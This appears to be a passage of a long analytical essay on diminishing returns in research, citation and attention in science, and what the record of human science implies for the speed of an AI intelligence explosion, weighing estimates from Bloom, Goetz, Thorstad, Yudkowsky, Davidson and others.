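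φ falls as the field ages. The twentieth problem takes 1.6 times as much effort as the tenth, which corresponds to a φ of about −0.7. The hundredth takes 11.5 times as much as the fiftieth, which corresponds to a φ of about −3.5.

Researchers who work on all problems at once still solve the easy ones first, even if they don't know in advance which ones are easy. In Cotton-Barratt's simulation of this case, they solve 58 problems with 1,000 units of effort and 81 with 2,000. The return to extra effort falls by a factor of about 1.4 between those points, less than the factor of 2 that a logarithmic law predicts, because more of the effort goes to the few problems left.

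The argument depends heavily on how difficulty is distributed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, objects that models of this kind largely assume their conclusion. For example, if there are ten times as many problems at each higher order of magnitude of difficulty, solutions grow roughly as the square root of effort. The law also fails if a few discoveries are worth far more than all the others, since progress then depends on when researchers find them.

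Technology can still progress impressively if discoveries follow a logarithmic law. Each time the total production of a good doubles, its cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt explains this by supposing that manufacturers put effort into efficiency in proportion to what they produce, and that each breakthrough multiplies the effect of earlier ones. If doubling the effort brings 14 breakthroughs, each of which cuts the cost by 2%, the cost falls by about 25%. The cost therefore falls exponentially when production grows exponentially, and he suggests that Moore's law works this way.

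Cotton-Barratt's 100 problems are a fixed list, but he notes that in most fields more research raises more questions. If each solved problem led to another of the same difficulty, researchers would never have to move on to harder ones. The effort per discovery would then stay constant, so φ would rise only to 0. For φ to reach 1, new problems would have to be easier to solve than the old ones were, and keep getting easier.

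### The burden of knowledge

New researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that they respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly. Both reduce what one person can discover alone, so researchers work in larger teams.

Benjamin Jones derived six predictions from this theory and tested them on records of individual inventors, which were consistent with all six. Inventors were older at their first patent, were more specialised, and worked in larger teams. The theory also fits the trends towards longer doctorates and more collaboration among academics.

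Starting research later only modestly reduces the time available for it. If people begin training at 20 and retire at 60, lengthening training from five years to ten cuts their research years from 35 to 30, or by 14%. Specialisation could slow discovery much more. Suppose each person can learn a fixed number of results and every discovery requires a team that knows the whole field. The team must then double whenever the field doubles in size, which alone would give a φ of −1.

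Specialisation also limits how many ideas can be combined by one person. If ten specialists each know a different hundred of a field's thousand ideas, only about a tenth of the possible pairs are made up of ideas known to the same specialist, and the specialists have to find the rest by talking to each other.

Most discoveries require knowing much less than the whole field. An engineer can put a light bulb in a car without knowing how Edison chose the filament, and a good theory can replace many facts that students once had to memorise. Other causes could explain part of Benjamin Jones's evidence. Teams may have grown because instruments became larger, and inventors may start later because they wait longer for a job. His data make it likely that the burden of knowledge is real, but they don't measure how much effort it adds to each discovery.

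### Tools for research

Some discoveries, such as instruments, notation and computers, make further research easier. *The prominent and heterogeneous gender disparities in scientific novelty* (2024), a study of biomedical theses, uses Cockburn and colleagues' phrase for such discoveries, "general purpose inventions in the method of invention".

A new instrument can make an impossible problem easy. In January 1610 Galileo took a week with his telescope to find four moons of Jupiter, which nobody could have identified with the naked eye. In terms of Cotton-Barratt's example, the telescope added easy problems to a field where only hard ones were left. Better notation has a less dramatic effect but helps more people. Multiplying 48 by 37 is routine in Arabic numerals, but multiplying XLVIII by XXXVII is awkward enough that Roman merchants used an abacus.

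Discoveries raise φ only if they keep leading to better tools, as when engineers use computers to design faster chips. A single tool, such as a computer that lets every researcher work twice as fast, raises *a* but leaves φ unchanged, so it does not produce self-reinforcing growth.

The steps that tools don't speed up also limit how much faster research can become. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of calculation and 20 hours of thinking and writing. A computer that calculates ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 28, and one that is a thousand times faster cuts it to just over 20. Faster computers don't shorten the 20 hours of thinking and writing, so they can't make the project more than five times faster.

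Genome sequencing is an extreme example from biology. The first human genome took more than a decade and cost about $3 billion, while a laboratory can now sequence one in a day or two for less than $1,000. The lower cost allowed some research that nobody could have afforded before, but cells still take time to grow, and doctors still have to wait years to see whether a treatment prolongs life.

### Conditions for an exponent of 1

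These effects multiply. Suppose that each time knowledge doubles, the remaining problems take twice as much effort, and longer training and larger teams add another 25%. Without better tools, each discovery would take 2.5 times as much effort. Tools that made researchers 2.5 times as productive would only cancel the increase, leaving φ at 0. For φ to reach 1, tools would have to make researchers five times as productive with every doubling of knowledge.

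The estimates in the last section suggest how far the real economy is from this. If φ is −1.5, a fixed number of researchers works at about 35% of its previous speed after productivity doubles, even with the tools invented in the meantime. A φ of 1 requires them to work at 200%, so tools would have to multiply their speed by a further 5.7 with every doubling. If φ is 0.5, which is possible if researchers mostly get in each other's way, the further multiple is only 1.4. In either case, the tools would have to speed up the slowest step in research.

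Weitzman's loop is less demanding because φ only has to be 0, which means that tools need only keep the effort per useful idea constant. Higher output then provides the rest of the feedback by funding larger research budgets, provided that money can buy more research without more people. But this growth requires ever more spending, so it would not occur in a scientific community with a fixed budget.

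For a fixed community, an exponent φ of 1 is most plausible in a young field with a new instrument. Easy problems are still plentiful, there is little existing work to learn, and early results help researchers improve the instrument. As the field matures, researchers use up the easy problems and spend a growing share of their time on steps that the instrument doesn't speed up, so φ falls. For φ to stay at 1 across science as a whole, new fields would have to open fast enough to offset the decline in all the older ones.

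## Whether the organisation of science is the limiting factor

Goetz argues for reform because he thinks scientists make far more discoveries than their colleagues notice. If each of a field's N researchers reads c papers a year, they do cN readings in total. Most of those readings are of papers by a few people whose work others already cite. As the field grows, its members make more discoveries, but the number of researchers with a wide readership grows much more slowly than N.

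### A fixed budget of reading

Surveys provide estimates of c. Tenopir, King and colleagues found in *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* that faculty at five American universities read about 21 articles a month in 2012, or roughly 250 a year. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Scientists Reading Less?* (2014) gives 264 for the same year, which is not statistically different from the 2005 figure. The number had grown for decades before 2005, partly because scientists read faster, with the average time per article falling from 48 minutes in 1977 to 31 in 2005.

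If everyone reads 250 papers a year (c = 250) and writes two, the average paper gets 125 readings, whether the field has 1,000 members or 100,000. The number of papers that most of the field can know is also fixed. In a field of N people, a paper needs N/2 readings to reach half of them, so at most 2c papers a year, or 500, can do so. That is a quarter of all papers in the field of 1,000 people and one in 400 in the field of 100,000.

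Goetz added that readings follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most-read researcher has half as many readings as the first, the third has a third as many, and so on. The distribution gives two very different answers, depending on what counts as a wide readership.

| | 1,000 researchers | 100,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with at least 1,000 readings a year | 33 | About 2,070 |
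| Researchers with at least as many readings as the field has members | 33 | 20 |

Goetz's conclusion therefore holds for fame within the whole field, but not for reaching 1,000 readings, which becomes 62 times as common when the field grows a hundredfold. Many discoveries need only the smaller audience. For example, a better way to purify a protein is useful once it reaches the laboratories that purify that protein. On MegaEarth, 700,000 people as able as Newton could not all be famous, but each could have readers who build on their work.

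### Cumulative advantage

Goetz also claimed that merit has almost nothing to do with who gets the attention. He wrote that in a model that splits citation into random searching of the literature and the quality of papers, the random part explains "nearly 100% of the data".

Chance can produce large differences in citations between equally good papers. Suppose two such papers have one citation each, and every new citation goes to one of them with odds in proportion to the citations it already has. The first new citation is a coin toss, but the paper that gets it has a two-in-three chance of getting the next. By the time they have 100 citations between them, every split from 1 and 99 to 99 and 1 is equally likely, so there is about an even chance that one paper has at least three times as many as the other. If a separate coin toss decided each new citation, that chance would be less than one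 in a million.

Copying would explain this process, which is called cumulative advantage. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Copied citations create renowned papers?* models a scientist who picks three papers at random, cites them, and copies each of their references with a probability of one in four. Scientists can find a paper directly or through any paper that cites it, so a paper with K citations has a chance of roughly 3(1 + K/4)/N of being cited by each new paper, where N is now the number of papers. A paper with 100 citations is 26 times as likely to be cited as a paper with none.

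The two researchers compared the copying model with data on about 24,000 physics papers, 44 of which had 500 citations or more. If citations had been distributed at random, the chance of any given paper reaching 500 would have been less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰. Under the copying model, which assumes no differences in quality between papers, the chance is one in 600, which gives 40 such papers.

The fit is impressive, but it covers only how many papers have each number of citations. A lottery could reproduce a country's distribution of incomes without showing that people get their incomes by lottery. The fit doesn't even determine how much scientists copy. In the model in *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011), scientists pick five papers and copy 14% of their references, and the model again predicts the right number of papers with over 500 citations.

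The model also contradicts the conclusion Goetz drew from it. In its long-run solution, the number of papers with any given number of citations is proportional to the size of the literature. A field with ten times as many papers would have ten times as many with over 500 citations, so this kind of recognition grows with the literature.

Misprints are better evidence of copying. One famous physics paper had 4,301 citations, and 196 of them contained an error in the volume, page or year. There were only 45 different errors, and one appeared 78 times. If the 45 people who made a new error looked at the original and the other 151 copied, the copying rate among citers was about 77%. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate from 12 such papers that scientists copy 70–90% of citations. But somebody can read an article carefully and still take the page number from another paper's reference list, so the share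 of citations to unread papers may be much lower.

### Differences between papers

The simple copying model makes the oldest papers the most cited, and it predicts far too few highly cited papers among those published in the same year. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore changed it so that scientists pick recent papers and copy references from them. In this version, papers with more than about 200 citations are rare, so the limit is still too low. They then let papers differ in "fitness", the probability that a scientist who considers a paper will cite it, which raised the limit for the fittest papers to about 300,000. So even the theory best known for explaining fame by chance can explain the most cited papers only by assuming differences between papers.

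Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combined cumulative advantage with fitness and with the fading of a paper's novelty over time. In their model, the number of citations a paper ever receives is

c∞ = 30(e^λ − 1)

where λ is the paper's fitness relative to others, and 30 stands for the typical length of a reference list. A fitness of 1 gives about 52 citations, and a fitness of 3 gives 573. Cumulative advantage here works as an amplifier, since a threefold difference in fitness becomes an elevenfold difference in citations. Using only the first five years of citations, the model gave a range that still contained the true count 25 years later for 93.5% of the physics papers tested.

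That success rate is weak evidence about the rare papers that matter most. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s and found that those with the most citations after 50 years had looked ordinary for their first ten. This is a difficulty for models that forecast from early citation counts. It is also a difficulty for Goetz, because under pure cumulative advantage the early leaders should stay ahead.

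Fitness also differs from quality because Wang and his co-authors infer it from citations, which depend partly on fashion and the authors' reputations. *Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers* (Golosovsky, 2019) gives the example of Jack Hubby and Richard Lewontin, who split one study of genetic variation into two companion papers in 1966 and swapped the order of their names. By 2018, the paper with the better-known Lewontin as first author had about 900 citations, and the other had about 500.

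Two studies come closer to separating merit from luck:

- Newman (2013), in *Prediction of highly cited papers*, returned to 50 papers he had singled out five years earlier because they had more citations than others published around the same time. The typical one had since multiplied its citations about fivefold, while papers in random control groups had roughly doubled theirs. Under pure cumulative advantage, both groups should have grown by the same factor. (He also reports a 15-fold gap in new citations, but he matched the groups only on their total, and a few famous papers can supply most of a total.)
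- Higham, Governale and Jaffe (2019), in *Ex-ante measure of patent quality reveals intrinsic fitness for citation-network growth*, measured the quality of patents without using citations. Their measure helped to predict later citations, alongside cumulative advantage and ageing.

Goetz's "nearly 100%" is therefore too high, and it is probably furthest off for the papers he cared about. In Golosovsky's simulations, a paper with an expected 10 citations can easily get 3 or 20, while one with an expected 1,000 usually gets between 700 and 1,200. Luck could leave a good paper with few citations, but it is not the main reason the most famous papers stand out.

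### Large fields

A milder version of Goetz's claim could still be true, in which new work struggles to get noticed once a field becomes crowded. Chu and Evans tested this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), using 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014. They divided the papers into 241 subjects and compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

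The list of most-cited papers was much more stable in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's rose from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top papers kept their yearly citations, while papers just outside the top 1% lost about 17% of theirs each year. New papers in large fields were also less likely ever to reach the top 0.1%. The ones that reached it took less than a year, compared with about nine years in a small field, so they can't have built up a following gradually.

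Some of this stability would arise even if scientists behaved as before. If two papers have expected counts of 20 and 22 citations a year, chance will reverse their order in about one year in three. If the field grows a hundredfold and the expected counts rise to 2,000 and 2,200, this will happen in about one year in a thousand. But chance doesn't explain why the top papers also took a larger share of citations. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

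The direction of causation is also uncertain. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider whether a young field may explore until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts more researchers. Field size still had an effect after they controlled for the passage of time, and experienced scientists also cited the classics more in crowded years. Both findings support crowding as at least part of the explanation.

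It is harder to estimate how much knowledge is lost to crowding. In electrical engineering, the share of citations going to the least-cited half of papers fell from 44% to slightly above 20%. But the field had grown tenfold, so if reference lists stayed the same length, those papers together received more than four times as many citations as before. Having the same most-cited paper for years can also be a sign of a healthy field. In molecular biology, a 1976 paper describing a way to measure protein was the most cited every year from 1982, while the field made enormous progress.

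### Six orders of magnitude

Science may waste most of its discoveries. Goetz guessed that a perfect reform would bring a million times more important advances each year, but reversing the fall in his own counts would bring only 1,000 to 10,000 times more.

For the total increase to reach a factor of a million, spending per scientist would have to have risen by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Suppose a scientist costs $250,000 a year today, including equipment and staff. A hundredfold rise since 1800 would put the cost then at $2,500 in today's money, not far from an ordinary person's income at the time. A thousandfold rise would put it at $250, which nobody could have lived on. Much of the real increase is also higher pay, which Bloom and colleagues rightly exclude from research effort. Counting money therefore adds something to the three or four orders of magnitude, but adding two more is generous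 and adding three is implausible.

Huebner's history lists about 8,600 important events, including roughly 40 a year in the late twentieth century. The table shows how long it would take for the total to grow a thousandfold if the yearly number were permanently higher.

| Rise in advances per year | Time to a thousandfold stock |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 214 years |
| 10,000 times | 21 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 11 weeks |

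Goetz was right that a millionfold rise would resemble a fast singularity, even without feedback. But his counts support a smaller rise, so even a complete recovery would be a slow take-off.

### Replies in the thread

Several participants in the 2014 discussion doubted that there was so much to recover, because earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One asked how many times anyone expected general relativity to be invented.

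Another participant had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In their first paper, Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov put the material on a base, attached a few wires and measured how it conducted electricity at low temperature. Many laboratories could have done this experiment, and it earned them a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required laying boron nitride on a large, flawless sheet of graphene, adding a second sheet that must not touch the first, placing wires at exact positions, and then destroying the base underneath. The participant had done one of the simple experiments and could not do another as simple in the same area. This is a clear case of simple experiments running out within one small field, though it doesn't show how quickly new fields open.

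Goetz replied that easy discoveries explain only why fame is unequal between periods. In his "attention and accretion" model, people gain fame in proportion to the fame they already have, and the total fame in a field is constant. This would explain inequality both at any one moment and over time, leaving little for the exhaustion of easy discoveries to explain. But the model addresses only fame, and redistributing fame would not have stopped the graphene experiments from becoming harder to perform.

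He allowed that exhaustion might be strong if something equally strong cancelled it. Perhaps researchers work on the most rewarding problems until returns fall below some level, improve their tools until returns rise above it, and then return to the problems. Returns on the problems under study would stay roughly constant. This is plausible and fits his view that discovery scales while recognition doesn't. But constant returns mean a feedback exponent φ of 0, even if colleagues notice everything, so this suggestion counts against synergy.

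The graphene researcher also asked what would happen if governments cut science back to its size in the 1700s. If extra scientists achieve almost nothing, removing them should do almost no harm, which the researcher found very dubious. Goetz could answer that if colleagues notice only the best 40 results a year, the best 40 of a million should be better than the best 40 of a thousand. The cut would then lower the quality of recognised advances but not their number. That answer fits his counts but contradicts his conclusion, because it means that the extra scientists were contributing all along.

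### What reform has achieved

There is direct evidence that useful knowledge goes unnoticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson described what he called "undiscovered public knowledge", conclusions that follow from published papers but that nobody has drawn because no one has read the relevant papers together. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped patients with the primary form of the disease. He later linked magnesium to migraine in the same way. These cases show that Goetz's problem is real, but they are too few to show whether such connections would add 1% to medical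 knowledge or double it.

In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso estimated how much funding methods matter by comparing biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished ones funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute funds people for years at a time and tolerates early failure, while the NIH mostly funds specific projects. The institute's scientists produced about twice as many papers in the most-cited 1%, and also more papers that hardly anyone cited. The funding was not assigned at random, and the institute may be good at spotting talent, so a doubling is probably an upper estimate of the funding method's effect.

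A more recent comparison shows that the answer depends on the measure. Zheng et al. (2026), in *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants funded by National Institutes*, found that NIH grants to universities were better at producing papers and citations, while the agency's own laboratories had more effect on clinical practice.

Some funders now choose partly by lottery. In a 2018 study, 43 reviewers scored the same 25 NIH applications and hardly agreed on any of them, so precise rankings near the cut-off are often arbitrary. According to Huxiu's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), applications to the British Academy rose by about 70% after it began drawing lots among proposals that met its standard. A foundation in Hamburg that draws lots before review cut the estimated cost of reviewing by 68%. These changes improved access and saved time, but the trials did not measure discoveries.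 Even if applications and reviews took up a fifth of scientists' working time, saving 68% of that would give them only 17% more time for research.

The evidence might be poor because the question has not been studied properly. *New Science's Report on the NSF* (Faherty 2026) argues that most proposals for reforming the National Science Foundation, America's main funder of basic science outside medicine, can't currently be judged, because funders run too few experiments and there is no accepted way to measure the quality of research. Untried reforms could still produce large gains. But the best gain measured so far is a doubling, and Goetz's thousandfold recovery would require ten such gains to compound.

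### A higher level or a different law

A reform that doubles what each researcher produces also leaves the growth law unchanged. For example, a field might start with a stock of knowledge of 1 and add 0.04 a year, with φ at 0 and a fixed number of researchers. For this field, the table compares two efficiency improvements with a switch to synergy at the same initial pace.

| | Stock after 10 years | After 50 years | After 200 years |
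|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 1.4 | 3 | 9 |
| Output per researcher doubles | 1.8 | 5 | 17 |
| Output per researcher rises tenfold | 5 | 21 | 81 |
| φ rises to 1 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 2,981 |

Synergy takes about 90 years to overtake the one-time tenfold improvement, so the improvement is better for anyone who wants more knowledge within a lifetime.

Better organisation could raise φ if it removed a task that takes longer as the literature grows. Suppose every project takes a month of research plus a search for earlier results, and the search time doubles whenever the literature does. Once searching takes up nearly all the time, each doubling of knowledge almost halves the rate of discovery, and φ approaches −1. A perfect index would remove the search and bring φ back to 0, because every project would then take a month however large the literature was. For φ to reach 1, the month of research would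 also have to halve with every doubling of the literature, and no index or funding rule can make that happen.

An experiment could in principle show whether a reform raises scientific output once or changes the law by which it grows. A funder would reform one group of laboratories and leave a similar group unchanged. If the reform caused a one-time doubling, the reformed group's yearly output would immediately be twice the other group's, and the ratio would stay at two. Under synergy, with the numbers in the table, the reformed group's output would be only 49% higher after ten years but 7.4 times as high after 50. A ten-year trial would therefore favour the one-time doubling, even though synergy would raise output more in the long run.

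## What the human record says about AI take-off

In the 2014 thread, someone asked Goetz how much the lack of a fast take-off among organisations should lower expectations of one among AIs. The answer depends on why organisations have not taken off. Perhaps discovery gets harder so quickly that no researcher, human or AI, could keep speeding it up. Or perhaps the obstacles are human limits, since people take decades to train and can't read everything their colleagues write. Either explanation would account for the slow growth seen so far, so the historical record alone isn't enough to tell which is correct.

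The human record counts against the more optimistic view that any large community of able researchers eventually takes off. Suppose someone gives that view a probability of 20%, and gives 40% to each of the two explanations for why human science is slow. AI could take off if either the optimistic view or the explanation about people is right, so the probability that it could is 60%. If history rules out the optimistic view, each explanation rises to 50%, and the probability that AI could take off falls to 50%. The record of human organisations is therefore some evidence against an AI take-off, but only weak evidence. A firmer answer needs evidence about why human science is slow.

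### Obstacles for any researcher

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that AI would meet much the same obstacles as people. He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical resources run short, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

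Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in America, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. He grants that AI could master a large body of knowledge more easily than people can, which would lighten the burden of knowledge. But he thinks easy discoveries run out because of the problems themselves, so changing the researchers would not prevent it.

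Thorstad is right that a new angler doesn't restock the pond, but more anglers can still catch fish faster. If each fish takes 50% more work than the last, and the number of anglers doubles after every catch, each fish takes only 75% as long as the one before. The researcher Jaime Sevilla made a similar objection in the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper, writing that growth can be hyperbolic even with strongly diminishing returns. Thorstad replied that his paper treats diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, not as decisive, and that he wants a strong argument that growth would overcome them. Sevilla added that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful work and output can be spent on more AI workers. Thorstad answered that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one.

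His point about bottlenecks applies to any workforce. Even if AI does everything else in a laboratory instantly, the work can't go faster than the experiments.

The argument about computing power is weaker. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites evidence that performance at chess, Go and weather prediction rose only linearly while computing power rose exponentially. But chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so playing strength rose exponentially too. Intelligence also has no natural unit, and a take-off depends on how much faster a better AI makes the next improvement.

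Thorstad also examines a claim by the philosopher David Chalmers that closely resembles synergy. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet helped to create the computer. Thorstad answers that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. An exponent of 1 is most plausible in a young field with a new instrument, so Turing's success is weak evidence that the exponent would stay at 1.

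### Researchers who can be copied

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, agreed with Goetz about the facts but reached the opposite conclusion to Thorstad's. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he judged that human science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. He considered charitable explanations, such as harder problems or discoveries that have to happen in sequence, and admitted that the sociology of science was not his field. But he thought the most likely causes were faults in human bureaucracy and process, which a single AI running on more hardware need not share.

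Yudkowsky's example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played in 1999 against a team of more than 50,000 people, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual member, but Kasparov won. The team's members could share their thinking only in words, whereas AIs could copy the best player's skill to everyone else. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence.

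An AI researcher can be copied, which changes what research effort depends on. A country has to raise and educate people to double its number of scientists, but a company can double its AI researchers by doubling its computing power or making its software twice as efficient. An AI's discoveries could also improve the AI itself, while inventions such as writing, science and computers have not made human brains larger or faster.

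Yudkowsky illustrates this with Moore's law. Suppose computing speed doubles in 18 months when humans do the research. If the researchers run on the computers, the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't trust the number, but he thinks researchers who speed themselves up should make progress faster than the old trend.

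The calculation treats human research effort as constant, although it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Correcting this makes little difference. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a φ of 0.8 for transistors. If research effort rises in proportion to transistor density, the combined exponent is then 1.8 instead of 2. Starting from a doubling time of two years, the formula reaches infinity after 3.6 years instead of 2.9. The assumption that better chips would speed up every part of the work, including the construction of chip factories, is far more doubtful.

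Even with strong feedback, long delays can prevent a fast take-off. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which every 10,000 neutrons led to 10,006 in the next generation. The reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same ratio on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In science, the delay is the time it takes for a discovery to improve the next researcher. That takes years if a student has to learn it, but perhaps months if a company has to train a new model.

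### Returns to software research

The best-developed version of Yudkowsky's argument is the software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of computers. Davidson gives an example in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2024). One AI takes three months to write three papers, which double the efficiency of its software, so that two copies can run on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress accelerates. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows. Progress therefore accelerates even if each doubling is harder than the last, provided it takes less than twice as much work.

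Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this condition with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Growth is exponential if r is 1, accelerates if r is higher and slows if r is lower. In the notation used here, ignoring duplicated effort, the feedback exponent φ is 1 − 1/r if the workforce is fixed, and 2 − 1/r if research effort rises in proportion to software.

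The table applies this formula to their central estimates for several fields. It starts with a doubling time of one month, their illustrative figure for fully automated AI research. The last row applies it to the American economy, using the φ of −1.5 from Bloom and colleagues' data.

| Field | r | Exponent with a fixed workforce | Exponent if effort rises with software | Time to grow a thousandfold |
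|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 2.5 months |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 4 months |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 4.8 months |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 7.7 months |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 25 months |
| American economy | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | About 1,500 years |

No field in the table shows synergy with a fixed workforce. Four fields would still accelerate if their own results supplied the researchers, and three would meet Goetz's six-month definition of a fast take-off. Even an accurate estimate of φ from the human record can therefore be a poor guide to AI take-off.

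The estimates are rough, however. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant field, but the estimates for it range from 0.8 to 2.4. The underlying study measured research effort by counting authors, and it measured the cost of training systems, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running them. Even below the threshold, progress could be fast for a while. With an r of 0.7 and the same one-month start, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

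More efficient software lets a company run more copies of an AI without making any copy better. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that even a large number of first-year students would not add up to one outstanding researcher. In his model, an explosion therefore requires AI both to become more efficient at the research tasks it can do and to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. The returns to efficiency and capability must each exceed 1, and a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from the speed of efficiency gains, on which existing estimates differ tenfold.

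Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI progress could sustain its own acceleration only if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point, which is still too small but seems to be growing.

Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700. That corresponds to a growth constant of a = 0.94 per year, almost the same as in Goetz's equation with time in years. This growth isn't evidence of synergy, because the number of researchers and the supply of computers grew too. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement still takes more than seven years.

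A shortage of computing power could break the loop, since AI researchers need it to run experiments as well as to think. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds in its baseline estimate that research labour can substitute for computing power, but the result reverses once the rising cost of frontier experiments is included. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that some software improvements may help only at larger scale, though it calls the evidence for this shaky. Davidson considers the need for experiments the strongest objection, and suggests that AIs could partly overcome it by catching bugs beforehand and stopping uninformative runs early. He also notes that few fields have suddenly received a vast amount of thinking while their other inputs stayed the same. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes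 the disagreement among experts to this lack of strong evidence.

### Goetz's argument from evolution

In 2009 Goetz gave another reason to think that human science is a poor guide to AI take-off. He argued that evolution gets increasing returns from information, while science gets diminishing ones. If so, diminishing returns are not inherent to information, and a better reasoner could infer far more from what people already know. An AI might then advance a long way before it needed new experiments.

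Evolution seems to have sped up. Life remained single-celled for most of its history, and nearly all animals appeared in the last 600 million years or so. Yudkowsky similarly points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it.

Goetz himself called the analogy between evolution and science the weak point. Their returns are in different units: the complexity or capability of organisms for evolution, and the number of distinctions people can make for science. Evolution also involves a constant supply of new data, since every organism that lives or dies is a new trial, so increasing returns in evolution would not show that anyone can get increasing returns from a fixed set of observations. Finally, we belong to a lineage in which intelligence evolved, so our history may make the process look easier than it usually is.

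His conclusion could still be partly right. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome came entirely from published papers, and an AI that had read everything might find many more such links. But no reasoner can extract information that isn't in the data. Yudkowsky suggests a test of whether thinking or data limits a field. Most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep, which implies that researchers are the scarce resource. Telescopes and particle accelerators run on crowded schedules, so faster thinkers would mostly spend longer waiting for them. Mathematics is at the other extreme because it needs hardly any instruments.

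### Production and absorption

AI should therefore speed up discovery first in mathematics, and the events of 2026 fit this. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, far more than any human research group could produce. Estimating a growth constant would require data on several such releases, not just one, including the computing power and human help used for each.

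New results are easier to absorb in mathematics in at least one way, because software can confirm that a proof written in a suitable formal language is correct without anyone reading it. But people still have to decide which results matter and learn to use them.

In AI research, one sign of rising production would be a growing share of work that AI agents finish without help. That share can't be treated as a growth constant, because it can't exceed 100%, but it limits how much agents can speed up research. If agents did a quarter of the work and checking it took no time, research could go at most 1.33 times as fast. The limit would be 2 times as fast if they did half the work, and 10 times if they did 90%.

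In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the number of papers has soared without a matching rise in progress, and that AI could make this worse. They compare increasing production to adding lanes to a road when a toll booth is causing the queue. Their argument is close to Goetz's view that limited attention holds science back. If they are right, the growth constant should be large for papers but small for knowledge that people use.

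They took a more general position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which distinguishes advances in AI methods from their spread through society and argues that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI spreads. If they are right, even very rapid growth in what AI can do would reach the rest of society at a speed closer to that of past technologies.

Their argument is strongest where people have to absorb the results. A new cancer drug has to pass clinical trials, and doctors have to learn when to prescribe it. But few people need to read about a better training algorithm, because a company can simply use it to train its next model. AI research therefore depends less than most fields on the scarce attention that Goetz blamed for the slowness of science.

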